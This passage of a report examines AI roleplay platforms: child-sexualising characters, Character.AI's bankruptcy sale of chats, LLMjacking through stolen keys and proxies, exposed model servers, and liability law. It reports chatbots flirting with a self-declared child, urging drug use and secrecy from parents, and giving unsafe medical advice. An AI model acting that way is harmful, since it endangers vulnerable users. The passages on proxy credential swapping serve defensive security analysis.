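Some cards listed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as suitable for the roleplay. All three companies prohibit this use, and a card's claim doesn't prove that the model took part. But these claims show how responsibility can be divided in set-up B, where one company hosts the card and another company's model receives it.

Graphika found that roleplayers on Reddit broadly agreed that minors should stay off platforms with adult content, but agreed less about which fictional scenarios should be off limits. Few contributors to 4chan's technology board seemed concerned.

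A year earlier, Fortune China's *AI大模型刺激儿童色情业发展* (2024), the Chinese edition of a Fortune investigation, had reported more than 500 scenarios on Chub AI that sexualised children. Graphika's later figure is much higher, but differences in method could explain some of the increase. Chub AI's founder, Lore, compared the site to Archive of Our Own, a fan fiction library. He told Fortune that he was "disappointed, but unsurprised" by the part of his community that wanted roleplay that sexualised children.

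The comparison with fan fiction is partly valid, because a written story about an invented child has no child victim in the way a photograph does. The academics and child-abuse specialists Fortune consulted found the material hard to classify legally and ethically. Unlike a finished story, though, a character responds to the user and continues for as long as the user wants. Graphika argues that such roleplay can lead users to illegal material, including images of abuse. Testing that claim would require following users over time, which Graphika's counts don't do.

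Chub AI later gave a fuller account of its practices when eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator, questioned four companion services about the period from July to September 2025. According to eSafety's *Findings from transparency notices on AI companion apps*, Chub AI's terms prohibited using the service to generate child sexual exploitation material. The company said that when it detected abuse images in a user's prompts, it removed them, reported them to the authorities and deleted the account. But it had no staff dedicated to safety or moderation and did not check the input and output of all its models. It withdrew from Australia after receiving eSafety's questions.

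Character.AI suspended or banned users when it detected new abuse material in a model's output, but not when it detected a prompt requesting such material. It reported known abuse material in prompts to the US National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but not new material.

In the press, Nolan reports that a Character.AI character modelled on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein kept flirting with an adult journalist after she said she was a child. Users had held more than 3,000 conversations with the character, which Character.AI later removed. The platform failed to respond properly to a stated age, which it could have detected without deciding what fiction may depict.

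The law is clearer on images than on text. According to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI chatbots and child sexual abuse*, the British charity acted on 17 reports of AI-generated abuse images from a single character website between 1 June and 7 August 2025. Sixteen were in Category C, the least severe of Britain's three categories. The website hosted these criminal images alongside characters for sexual roleplay in text.

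### Imitations of real people, extremists and professionals

A character can harm people who never use the platform. In 2024 the BBC found characters on Character.AI that imitated Brianna Ghey, a British teenager murdered in 2023, and Molly Russell, who died by suicide at 14 after viewing self-harm material online. Fortune later found characters based on Setzer on the same platform, which his mother was suing. A classifier for sex, violence or self-harm could miss these characters if they were friendly, because the harm to a bereaved family comes from the name and the photograph.

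Extremist characters appear to be rare. Graphika found no more than 50 on any of the five platforms, each of which had tens or hundreds of thousands of characters. The best-documented examples are six imitations of Adolf Hitler spread across the platforms. Graphika placed these among characters that share messages consistent with his ideology, which a Hitler character in a history lesson or a war story might not do. Characters based on mass shooters seemed to be mostly for erotic roleplay, with the killings as backstory. Graphika argues that such characters can change how users perceive real violence, but its study did not measure whether they do.

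Characters that pose as professionals are a more immediate danger because users may follow their advice. On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania's medical board took action over a character that allegedly presented itself as a licensed doctor, according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). NewsX's second-hand account of journalists' tests describes another doctor character that told a user how to stop taking antidepressants without supervision.

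Therapist characters are also popular. *No license required* (Consumer Federation of America, 2026) tested five of the most-used therapist and psychiatrist characters on Character.AI by discussing mental health concerns with them. The platform had been popular for years by then, so moderators are unlikely to have overlooked such widely used characters. A label saying that everything is fiction may be enough for a pirate character, but people who open a chat with a therapist character often want help with a real problem.

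State attorneys general say that users also told therapist and physician characters about self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts. A real therapist has a professional duty to keep these disclosures confidential, while Character.AI had its own privacy policy. The company went bankrupt in October 2026.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy and the chats

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 under Chapter 11, which lets a US company keep operating while it reorganises or sells its assets. In *An Update on Character.ai*, the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds". The lawsuits were therefore part of the explanation, along with the company's computing costs.

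Two days later, 40 attorneys general filed a notice with the bankruptcy court in Delaware. Several states had been investigating the company since Garcia's suit, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) lists further allegations, including that characters encouraged children to use illegal drugs, commit crimes and hide content from their parents. The states had tried and failed to agree terms with the company before it filed for bankruptcy.

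Their notice wasn't a lawsuit or a formal objection to a sale. It set out nine conditions for any buyer, which Bot Mutiny summarises:

- check ages by more than a self-declared date of birth
- restrict minors' open-ended chats
- remove characters that claim to be therapists, doctors or lawyers
- provide safeguards for users in crisis
- run a privacy programme
- offer advertising opt-outs that work across devices
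- train models on chats only as far as users or parents validly agreed
- let all users delete their data before a sale
- stop misleading people about safety or about whether characters are human

The states wanted binding conditions because Character.AI's limits on minors were voluntary. A new owner could reverse them, and they worked only for users the company had correctly identified as minors.

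The sale process moved quickly and at first took little account of these requests.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 4 November | Court approves the bidding rules |
| 5 November | Company files a standard contract for buyers, with none of the nine conditions |
| 16 November | Smirks and Pangs signs a contract to buy the platform for $10 million |
| 24 November | 42 attorneys general announce their opposition; judge approves Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder |
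| 2 December | Company announces the auction's winners |
| 7 and 8 December | Court hearing on the sale |
| About 31 December | Planned completion |

*Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions* (Rijo, 2026) notes that the court could still add protections in its order approving the sale. The contract Smirks and Pangs signed eleven days later addresses privacy, age checks and minors only through statements by Character.AI that expire when the sale closes. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contract also requires a court order that lets the chats move without users' further consent and protects the buyer from liability for earlier conversations.

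*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026), the company's notice to users and creditors, says that it seeks to sell its assets free of claims as far as bankruptcy law allows. A buyer would understandably want that protection, since nobody would pay much for a platform with an unknown number of lawsuits. After such a sale, families with unresolved claims would generally have to seek payment from what remained of the old company.

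The data for sale included IP addresses and other metadata as well as the chats, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026). Hong (2026), in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*, reports that it also included internal risk scores for users the company had flagged. Scores that help moderators find people in danger could also help an unscrupulous owner find the users who are easiest to exploit.

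Whether Character.AI had promised not to sell this information is disputed. Constantin reports that the states quote its privacy policy, which said "We do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". Bot Mutiny says the policy never promised not to transfer data. The two readings can both fit the text if selling a database to an advertiser differs from transferring it with the whole business, though an ordinary user would probably not have drawn that distinction.

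The bidder's identity added to the concern. Smirks and Pangs was formed on 13 November, one day before Character.AI chose it as the lead bidder for the platform. The company first asked the court to keep its financial backer confidential, then named Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm.

The auction raised the price and improved at least one of the terms. The winning bid was just over $32 million, of which $24.7 million is in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). Disney will pay $20 million for a non-exclusive licence to some of the company's intellectual property and for certain legal claims. If Smirks and Pangs fails to complete the purchase, a backup bidder, Immersive Holdings, can buy the platform.

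In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, the company denies that the deal is a sale of user data to a data buyer. It says the chats will move with the platform so that people can keep using their accounts, and that the accounts and data of users under 18 will not transfer. This at least partly answers one of the states' main objections.

The exclusion depends on how accurately the company knows users' ages. The states think Character.AI probably classified many minors as adults between 2022 and 2025, when its age checks were weak. The buyer could therefore receive the chats of a 14-year-old who claimed to be 19. Many users have also grown up since 13 March 2025, the date of the 2.1 million account count. Anyone older than about 16 years and 3 months then is now an adult. It is unclear from the announcement whether the chats they wrote as children will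 transfer. The states had asked the court to protect those chats too.

At the December hearing, the judge could approve the sale as it stands, add some of the states' conditions or refuse it. If the platform closed instead, users would lose their characters and stories, and the court would still have to decide what happened to the records.

### Why nearly all known cases come from hosted platforms

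Almost every case described above comes from a platform in set-up A, and most come from Character.AI. It is very hard to find documented cases of harm to users who used their own API key or ran a model at home. This could mean those arrangements are safer, but there are other explanations.

The number of known cases, *K*, depends on how many people use a set-up (*U*), the chance that a user comes to harm (*h*) and the chance that such a case becomes public (*p*):

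*K* = *U* × *h* × *p*.

If hosted platforms had 100 times as many users as fully local set-ups, and harm to a hosted user were ten times as likely to become public, equal risk per user would produce one known local case for every 1,000 hosted ones. Even if local roleplay were ten times as dangerous, there would be only one for every 100. With a few dozen known hosted cases, the most likely number of known local cases would still be zero. These ratios are guesses, because nobody has reliable figures for local use, but they illustrate why the absence of known local cases is only weak evidence that local roleplay is safer.

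Character.AI stores every exchange on its servers (TechSpot, *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*, 2026), so a court can order the company to produce a conversation. A parent can name the company in a lawsuit, and a journalist can open an account and test the same characters.

| | Set-up A | Set-up B | Set-up C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has a copy of the chat | Platform | Platform, and perhaps the host or router | User |
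| Who can receive a complaint | Platform | Platform or model provider | Nobody with access to the chat |
| Whom a family might sue | Platform | Unclear, since several companies took part | Unclear, since no company ran the chat |
| Main public evidence | Lawsuits, state investigations, press tests, companies' figures | Published cards | Cards available for download |

If someone died after chatting with a model on their own computer, a relative would have to find the program, recognise its importance and open the files. The user could also have deleted the program and its files. A coroner who heard about an "AI chatbot" might never learn which model wrote the replies.

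The eSafety figures show that a service's records depend heavily on its rules and staff. The regulator asked the four services how many reports from users and others worldwide they had confirmed as breaches of their terms in a three-month period.

| Service | Pornography | Child sexual exploitation and abuse | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 3,164 | 1,527 | 642 |
| Chai | 504 | 8 | 28 |
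| Chub AI | No rule | 47 | No rule |
| Nomi | 0 | 2 | 2 |

Counts of confirmed reports can mislead when used alone to compare platforms' safety. Character.AI confirmed about 32 times as many reports of child sexual exploitation as Chub AI, although its website had only about ten times the traffic. But Graphika had found thousands of sexualised child characters on Chub AI and only about a hundred on the other four platforms together. All 47 of Chub AI's reports concerned drawings and came from outside experts known as trusted flaggers. Chub AI had no confirmed reports about self-harm because its terms didn't mention it, so the lack of reports doesn't establish that the problem didn't exist.

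Public databases have the same weakness. The AI Incident Database's *Chub AI* page lists only one incident, Graphika's study of more than 10,000 characters. 404 Media's *Hacked ‘AI Girlfriend’ Data Shows Prompts Describing Child Sexual Abuse* could describe what users asked of Muah.ai, a small uncensored service, only because a hacker had stolen its database.

The number of users explains part of Character.AI's prominence, but probably not most of it. Janitor AI has attracted far fewer lawsuits, though its website receives about as many visits. Measured risk doesn't explain the difference either. Character.AI did better than most platforms in the test by Wei and colleagues, although that test didn't specifically cover suicide and self-harm or measure how attached users became.

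Age fits the pattern better. Character.AI admitted users from 13 and became very popular with them, whereas Janitor AI has always been for adults. In eSafety's 2026 survey of 1,950 Australians aged 10 to 17, 5% had used Character.AI, compared with 1% for Chai, 0.4% for Chub AI and 0.3% for Nomi. The last two figures represent only about eight and six children, so the difference between them is unreliable, but Character.AI's lead is clear. Children may be more vulnerable to a character's influence, and harm to a child is more likely to lead to a lawsuit because a parent can find the chats and has a strong reason to act. Having younger users therefore probably raises both *h* and *p*.

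Running a local model also takes some technical skill and suitable hardware, which keeps out many younger teenagers. This protection would shrink if the programs became easier to install. For a vulnerable adult who does run one, the risk per conversation could well be higher than on Character.AI, since there may be no classifier, helpline or moderator.

Restrictions on the largest platforms may already be changing where harm occurs. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism (2026) reports that users banned from stricter services looked for less restricted ones, including both large uncensored platforms and small, little-known sites. The Bureau reviewed dozens of companion and roleplay sites and found that some courted young users with characters built around bullying, coercion and self-harm. A fall in complaints about Character.AI could therefore mean that fewer teenagers are coming to harm,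 or that teenagers have moved to unmonitored services.

To reduce the uncertainty, investigators could ask which frontend the person used, which model wrote the replies, and whether a copy of the chat exists after every suicide or serious self-harm incident in which a chatbot may have played a part. Coroners and hospitals could record the answers without publishing anyone's conversations. Researchers could then compare some cases involving locally run frontends with cases from hosted platforms.

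## Stolen model access, exposed servers and leaked chats

Lawsuits reveal little about people who bring their own model, but security researchers have read some of the roleplay that takes place outside the big platforms, in cloud accounts that thieves were using and on hobbyists' servers that anyone on the internet could reach. Sysdig, a cloud security company, coined "LLMjacking" for the theft of model access, usually with a stolen key. The key's owner is billed for chats by the thief or the thief's customers.

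### Why roleplayers look for cheap access

Roleplay uses many tokens because the frontend resends the character card and the conversation with every message. With a context window of 8,192 tokens, a request in a long chat contains nearly 7,800 tokens and the reply perhaps 250. Someone who sends 100 messages in an evening pays for about 780,000 tokens of input and 25,000 of output. In 2024 Claude 3 Opus, then Anthropic's most capable model, cost $15 per million tokens of input and $75 per million of output. The evening would have cost about $13.60, and a month of such evenings about $400.

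Account bans add to the demand for stolen access. Sysdig's *The Growing Dangers of LLMjacking* (2024) lists people banned by a provider and people in sanctioned countries among the buyers. Lawful businesses also sought banned users as customers. Krebs on Security (2024), a journalist's website about cybercrime, reported that Chub AI's homepage carried the line "Banned from OpenAI?" and offered uncensored models from $5 a month.

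A reverse proxy connects the buyers to a model. The user's frontend sends each request to the proxy with a password or token issued by the proxy's operator. The proxy replaces this credential with one of its own keys and forwards the request to the provider. The provider can identify the account the key belongs to, but not the person chatting. Proxies also have legitimate uses, such as keeping a company's key off employees' computers. According to Sysdig, the keys behind roleplay proxies came from purchases, free trials and theft.

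Stolen keys also undermine the provider's account monitoring. If a proxy's customer repeatedly asks for something forbidden, the provider warns the key's owner, who could lose the account over requests they never made.

### What researchers found in 2024

Thieves were using the accounts of some of the security company Permiso's clients on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running models such as Claude. None of the clients had recorded the prompts, so Permiso set a trap, described in its *When AI Gets Hijacked*. Its researchers turned on recording in their own account and posted a key to it on GitHub, a website for sharing code, on 25 June 2024. Strangers tried the key within minutes.

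On 5 August one of the hijackers began to use the account heavily. Over two days Permiso counted more than 75,000 successful requests. Almost all were for sexual roleplay, and a small percentage involved the sexual abuse of children. Nearly all the requests came from one internet address, and the researchers concluded that somebody was running a roleplay service on the account. The experiment cost $3,500, or less than five cents a request.

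Permiso never identified the service. Almost every character name the researchers looked up was also on Chub AI, but this is weak evidence because people can use Chub AI cards in many other frontends. Chub AI told Krebs on Security that its models ran on its own infrastructure and that it took no part in such attacks.

Amazon noticed the published key on the first day and sent a warning. On 1 August it restricted what the key could do, but its standard restrictions didn't yet cover Bedrock. It blocked the roleplay service about 35 hours after the heavy use began, and added Bedrock to the restrictions around the time Permiso published its findings. Amazon objected that the researchers had deliberately ignored good security practice and then Amazon's warnings, and that no customer had been at risk. Both points are fair, but several of Permiso's clients had exposed keys in the same way by accident,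 and a hobbyist who overlooked the emails could also have left a key active for six weeks.

Sysdig found that about 95% of the prompts it captured from thieves were roleplay, most of it adult. This figure counts requests, not people, and may reflect only one or two busy services. Sysdig detected roughly 85,000 requests, and 61,000 of them arrived within three hours on 11 July 2024. Some thieves avoid accounts that record prompts, and nobody knows what those thieves used the models for.

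Sysdig's most quoted figure, over $46,000 a day, is an estimate of what an attacker's use of Claude 2 could cost the victim, not an actual bill. Sysdig raised the estimate to more than $100,000 a day for Claude 3 Opus.

### What one proxy cost

Sysdig's *LLMjacking targets DeepSeek* (2025) describes a proxy that sold 30 days of access for $30. The proxy's status page showed 132,651 prompts and 2.2 billion tokens in about four and a half days. Sysdig links such proxies to communities on 4chan and Discord that create characters and write adult roleplay.

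Sysdig puts the cost at almost $50,000, probably about twice the true amount. It averaged the input and output prices, which is correct only if users received as much text as they sent. The status page's figures average almost 16,700 tokens per prompt, which is consistent with frontends resending long stories. If a typical reply had 500 tokens, output was only 3% of the total.

The status page itself priced every token as input and arrived at $21,868. If output costs five times as much as input, the corrected figure is

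$21,868 × (0.97 + 0.03 × 5) ≈ $24,500,

or about $5,300 a day. Each subscriber paid a dollar a day, so an operator who bought the tokens honestly would have needed more than 5,000 subscribers to break even. When Sysdig took its snapshot, 18 people were using the proxy. The price made sense only because the owners of the keys were paying.

### How the trade has changed

By 2026 there was a general market for stolen model access. In *Operation Bizarre Bazaar*, Cohen and Fogel (2026) describe a campaign that their company, Pillar Security, observed through decoy servers in December 2025 and January 2026. The decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions. One part of the operation searched the internet for unprotected servers, another tested them, and a marketplace advertised on Discord and Telegram sold access to models from more than 30 providers at 40 to 60% below the usual price. By late January,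 though, most of the attack traffic came from a separate campaign looking for routes into companies' files and databases.

In 2024, thieves mostly wanted keys to cloud accounts. Operation Bizarre Bazaar also targeted models that people run on their own machines with programs such as Ollama, if the server had no password. A roleplayer who opens a home server to the internet to chat from a phone could be a target. The thieves would use the owner's electricity and graphics card instead of running up a cloud bill, so the owner might take longer to notice.

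Large organisations have lost much more. *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that Google's investigators saw fraudulent charges of over $100,000 in a single day, and totals of $1 million at some organisations. Sysdig's 2024 estimates no longer look exaggerated. Attackers most often got in through exposed or stolen cloud credentials, according to *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (The Hacker News, 2026).

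Google also found that some criminals now specialise in breaking in and others in reselling access. It calls the resellers' services "LLM Mixers" because they combine access to many models. *LLMjacking* (David, 2026) reports that one service offers an unlimited plan for about $60 a month, and that Google believes it runs on stolen keys. Some buyers want access for hacking rather than roleplay. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a hacking tool, sold on criminal forums, that uses stolen keys.

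Neither Pillar's account nor the coverage of Google's report mentions roleplay. Roleplayers may still be among the customers, since an unlimited plan suits anyone who exchanges long stories with a model. But their share of the market is probably well below 95% now that buyers can also use stolen access to write software and search for security flaws. Cheap open-weight models have also given roleplayers less reason to buy stolen access.

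The best-known lawsuit over this trade concerned images, not chats. Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people in December 2024, and in February 2025 it named four defendants, from Iran, the United Kingdom, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* places them at the centre of a group it calls Storm-2139. The company alleges that members used customers' exposed credentials to get into AI service accounts, altered what the services could do, and resold access. Buyers often made sexual images, some of celebrities.

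A court order let Microsoft seize a website that the group depended on. Members then blamed one another, and some wrote to Microsoft's lawyers. Microsoft published, but did not confirm, one email's claim that a proxy had more than 3,500 users. The alleged division of labour between toolmakers, resellers and users resembles the one behind the roleplay proxies, so a measure that stops one trade may well disrupt the other.

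### Servers that anyone could read

Strangers can sometimes read chats without stealing anything. In March 2025, the security firm UpGuard (2025) searched for public servers running llama.cpp, a free program for running open-weight models. It found about 400 at any given time, and 117 of them showed prompts to anyone who connected. A debugging feature exposed the prompts, and llama.cpp's documentation strongly advises against enabling it on servers in real use.

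Most of the 117 servers revealed nothing personal. Fifty showed a standard test question about physics and 44 showed no prompt. But the three with by far the longest prompts were running elaborate erotic roleplays, each on a different model. UpGuard checked two of them once a minute for 24 hours and collected 952 different messages from 108 scenarios. Five of the scenarios involved the sexual abuse of fictional children.

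The true number of messages may be higher, because the researchers would have missed a prompt if another replaced it within the same minute. The scenario count is even less exact, because UpGuard treated prompts as one scenario if their first 100 characters matched, so two stories that began with the same long main prompt would have counted as one.

One exposed request may contain the character card, the user's persona and dozens of earlier exchanges as well as the latest message. WIRED's *Sex-Fantasy Chatbots Are Leaking a Constant Stream of Explicit Messages* (2025) describes the leak as almost real-time. The people chatting may not have set up the servers themselves, in which case they had no way to know about the mistake or correct it.

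UpGuard considers the overall risk from llama.cpp low because so few of its servers are public. About 20,000 public servers were running Ollama at the time. Strangers couldn't read prompts on those servers as easily, but an open server can still let them use the model.

### When the leak includes a name

A hacker broke into Muah.ai in 2024 and stole both users' prompts and a list of customers, which was missing from the data UpGuard found. Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether their details appear in a breach, counted 1.9 million email addresses in the stolen data. The news site 404 Media reported that some of the prompts described child sexual abuse.

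An email address often contains a person's name or employer, so anyone with the data could match a sexual fantasy to a real person. Users with legal but embarrassing tastes therefore risk blackmail. The same match could help police identify someone who was abusing a child, although a prompt isn't evidence that its writer has abused one.

A separate email address for roleplay would have protected many Muah.ai users from casual identification. It gives less protection if the user pays by card under their own name or mentions their town and workplace in a story. Chats can also pass lawfully to a new owner, as Character.AI's chats will if the bankruptcy court approves the platform's sale.

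### A flaw in SillyTavern

Keeping chats on one's own computer avoids a breach at a platform, but flaws in the frontend can still expose them. In 2025 SillyTavern's developers published an advisory, CVE-2025-59159, for a flaw in every version before 1.13.4. SillyTavern runs as a web server on the user's machine, and the user opens it in a browser. Because of the flaw, a malicious website open in the same browser could get past the separation that browsers normally keep between sites and send commands to SillyTavern. The website could then read the user's chats, install harmful extensions or display a fake login page.

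SillyTavern 1.13.4 added a check that accepts requests only if they use an approved host name, the address a browser uses to find a server. The developers left the check off by default because it could break existing installations, so users who update also have to turn it on and list the host names they use. The advisory especially encourages this for people who reach SillyTavern over a home network without encryption.

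By default, SillyTavern accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, so anyone who wants to continue a story on a phone has to set up remote access. The project's documentation recommends using a private network between the user's own devices or a tunnelling service that controls who can connect. It tells users not to open a port on their router to the whole internet.

Extensions need as much care as the program itself. SillyTavern warns users that third-party extensions can pose security risks and that they should install them only from sources they trust. An extension can access the chats on the user's screen. A server plugin can do more because it runs with the program's own access to the computer, though plugins are off by default. Even a popular extension can become unsafe if someone steals the developer's account and releases a malicious update.

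### Who can read a chat

In each setup, some people can read a chat as part of running the service, and others can read it only if something goes wrong.

| Arrangement | Who may be able to read the chat | What could expose it to others |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted platform with its own model (A) | Platform and any host it pays | A stolen database, or a sale of the company |
| User's key on a hosted platform (B) | Platform, host and any router | A breach at any of these companies |
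| SillyTavern with a remote model | User, host and any router | A breach at the host or router, or a flaw in the frontend |
| Any frontend with an unknown reverse proxy | Everyone in the rows above who applies, the proxy's operator and the owner of the key | A breach of the proxy, or an operator who publishes the chats |
| Model on the user's computer (C) | Anyone who can use the computer | An open server, a harmful extension or a flaw in the frontend |

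Some of the services in the middle column don't keep the text. A host may delete it right after sending the reply, and a router may record only the number of tokens. But the user usually has to trust what the company says about this.

An anonymous proxy is the least private of these arrangements, although some people who use one chose a local frontend for its privacy. Some operators advertise that they don't record prompts, but Sysdig found that operators control the proxy's logging, so customers can't verify the claim. The owner of the stolen key may also be reading the prompts. One service hijacked an account belonging to Permiso, a security company, which recorded the sexual fantasies of the service's customers without their knowledge.

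### Precautions for users and small projects

A spending cap is the best protection against a ruinous bill, because it works even if the owner never learns of the theft. If a thief spends *r* dollars an hour and the owner notices after *t* hours, the loss is

*r* × *t* without a cap, and at most the cap with one.

The worst rate Google reported, $100,000 a day, would add up to about $33,000 over eight hours of sleep. Few hobbyists' accounts would allow that much spending, but even a hundredth of it would hurt. OpenRouter lets account owners set a budget, and prepaying for a small amount of credit has the same effect if automatic top-ups are off. Amazon's billing alarms offer less protection because they only notify the owner, who may be asleep.

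Replacing keys regularly, known as key rotation, helps less against a fast thief than against forgotten copies, such as a key in an old code file or in the settings of a website the user no longer visits. Permiso's bait attracted strangers within minutes, but if an owner changes a key every 30 days and a thief finds it at a random moment, it will work for another 15 days on average. After a suspected leak, the owner should cancel the key at once instead of waiting for the scheduled date.

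Using a different key for each frontend also helps. If one key shows unexpected charges, the owner knows which frontend to check and can cancel that key without interrupting the others. Sysdig recommends keeping keys out of source code and scanning for any left there by mistake. A volunteer who publishes a frontend's code should run such a scan before each release, because a key deleted from the latest version remains in the project's history.

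Any model server that other devices can reach needs a password. Cohen and Fogel argue that this alone stops opportunistic attacks like those they observed. They also recommend limiting how fast and how much each visitor can use a public service. A small project offering free chats could, for example, allow each account 100 messages a day, which is enough for an evening's story but of little value to a reseller. It should also switch off any debugging feature that displays prompts, and test the server from an outside connection to check what strangers can see.

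A project that stores chats can limit a future leak by keeping less text. If it deletes records after 30 days instead of two years, a thief who copies the database once gets about a twenty-fourth as much text, assuming steady use. But users would be upset to lose a story they had worked on for a year, so the project can keep saved stories until the user deletes them and remove the copies in server logs, error reports and old backups much sooner.

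Whether to record prompts is a harder decision. Ian Ahl, Permiso's head of threat research, told Krebs on Security that recording deters some thieves because they don't want to be watched. It also lets a victim find out what a stolen key was used for. But on an account that roleplayers use legitimately, the records would also contain their most private writing. A small project can usually detect theft by recording only the time, key and token count of each request and investigating any sudden rise in usage.

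## How responsibility could be divided among model makers, hosts, frontends and users

Most of the law on character chat is less than two years old, and the judges and legislators who wrote it had hosted platforms in mind. When one company supplies the website, the characters and the model, it is fairly clear who has to protect users. It is much less clear when users supply their own model, and when everything runs on a home computer, there may be no one with a legal duty to protect them.

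### The Garcia order

The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida issued the most detailed American ruling in May 2025, in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2025). Judge Anne Conway considered whether Megan Garcia's suit over her son's death could go ahead. At that stage a court assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides whether they would amount to a legal claim, so the order doesn't find that anyone did wrong.

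Garcia relied largely on product liability, under which a manufacturer can be liable for a defective product even if it was careful. Character.AI argued that its app was a service rather than a product. US courts also generally refuse to treat words and ideas as products. Conway cited earlier cases where courts refused to apply strict liability to the ideas in a violent video game or the text of Dungeons & Dragons books. But she also drew on a Florida case in which the court distinguished the Lyft app from the ideas it conveyed.

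The judge held that Character.AI was a product to the extent that Garcia's claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it. Garcia had complained that the app didn't confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, didn't let users exclude indecent content, and gave characters human mannerisms.

The distinction between design and text works well for a missing age check but is harder to apply to a language model. When a character types "Uhm" to seem nervous, the word is both a design choice and text. A model's tendency to agree with suicidal users comes from its training, but users encounter it only as text.

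The defendants also argued that the First Amendment protected users' right to receive the characters' words. Conway accepted that Character.AI could raise this right on its users' behalf, but she was "not prepared to hold" at that stage that the model's output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to video game characters without explaining why the comparison held. Conway drew on a Supreme Court justice's doubt about whether a person makes an expressive choice when they leave a decision to a language model.

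The civil-liberties group FIRE calls this analysis "cursory" on its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. The criticism has some force for roleplay, because the card author and the user both choose words, and a reader's interest in a tragic story doesn't depend on whether the model meant anything by it.

The order's reasoning about Google is relevant to anyone who supplies models to roleplay platforms. In Florida, a component maker is liable if the component was defective and caused the harm. It is also liable if it took a substantial part in building the component into a product, and this made the product defective and caused the harm. Conway wrote that Google would not have supplied a component if Character.AI had merely used similar technology that Google had made public. But she let the claim proceed because Garcia alleged that the underlying model was first built at Google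 and that the app could not have existed without Google's chips and cloud services.

Conway also let Garcia pursue a claim that Google had aided and abetted Character.AI. The claim requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial help with it. Garcia pointed to Google's internal research on the dangers of its own chatbot model. Conway distinguished cloud services tailored to one customer from routine ones. Google strongly disagreed with the ruling. It said it did not create, design or manage the app "or any component part of it", according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

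*Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, a post on Eric Goldman's blog, describes Character AI as a company that began inside Google, left, and then partly returned. Few model makers have such close ties to a roleplay platform. A provider that sells API access to everyone on the same terms looks more like a supplier of routine services. A host that built a custom fine-tune for one roleplay site would look more like Google as Garcia described it. A company that publishes open weights is somewhere in between. Its technology is public, but the weights are a working component and not just an idea, so a plaintiff could still argue that they were defective.

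The order is also relevant to frontends. Conway found that Garcia had sufficiently alleged a duty of care because the defendants had created a foreseeable risk that they could control. SillyTavern's volunteers also release a program to the public, but they have little control over it once someone installs it.

### What the settlement left undecided

Google and Character.AI agreed in January 2026 to settle a lawsuit linked to a teenager's suicide. The court dismissed the case and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or show good cause to reopen it, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). ABC 17 News reported that the defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and that the terms were not immediately available.

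No court therefore decided whether the app was defective, whether it caused the death, whether Google had supplied a component, or whether a model's words are speech. The Tech Justice Law Project, in *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025), called the decision "truly historic" on behalf of Garcia's legal team. One trial judge's order doesn't bind other courts, but it gives other plaintiffs an argument to copy. All the defendants either ran the app or had close ties to the company that did, so the order offers little guidance on the responsibility of a router, a stranger who wrote a character card, or a hobbyist who altered a model.

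### Who is an operator in California and New York?

State legislators have moved faster than the courts. California's SB 243, signed in October 2025, applies to "companion chatbots", which the state's *Business and Professions Code section 22601* defines as AI systems that give adaptive, human-like responses in natural language and can meet a user's social needs, including by sustaining a relationship over several interactions. The law excludes customer-service bots, stand-alone voice assistants and video game characters that can't discuss mental health, self-harm or sex. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* warns that whether the law covers other chatbots may depend on subjective readings, especially for general-purpose ones.

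The duties fall on the "operator", meaning anyone who makes a companion chatbot platform available to a user in California. An operator must have a protocol to prevent content about suicide and self-harm, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and publish details of the protocol. These requirements protect adults as well as children. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater, according to California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026).

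In September 2026 California added a second law, SB 1119, with much stricter protections for children. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026), drops the word "platform" and defines an operator as anyone who makes a companion chatbot available in the state. Operators must either find out users' ages or give everyone the protections meant for children. To find out ages, they rely mainly on a signal that another California law requires from the user's operating system or app store. That signal depends on the age someone entered when setting up the device, so it works best if a parent entered it.

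From July 2027, operators that admit children will also have to assess risks before launch and run a crisis protocol. By default, they must limit children to an hour per session and two hours a day, and switch off memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. Operators must take reasonable measures to stop characters from expressing romantic interest in a child, claiming to be human or encouraging emotional reliance.

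A platform that bars children has far fewer duties. It must check users' ages and publish a description of how it does so. Janitor AI, which has said it will check ages only where the law requires, would apparently have to start checking them in California.

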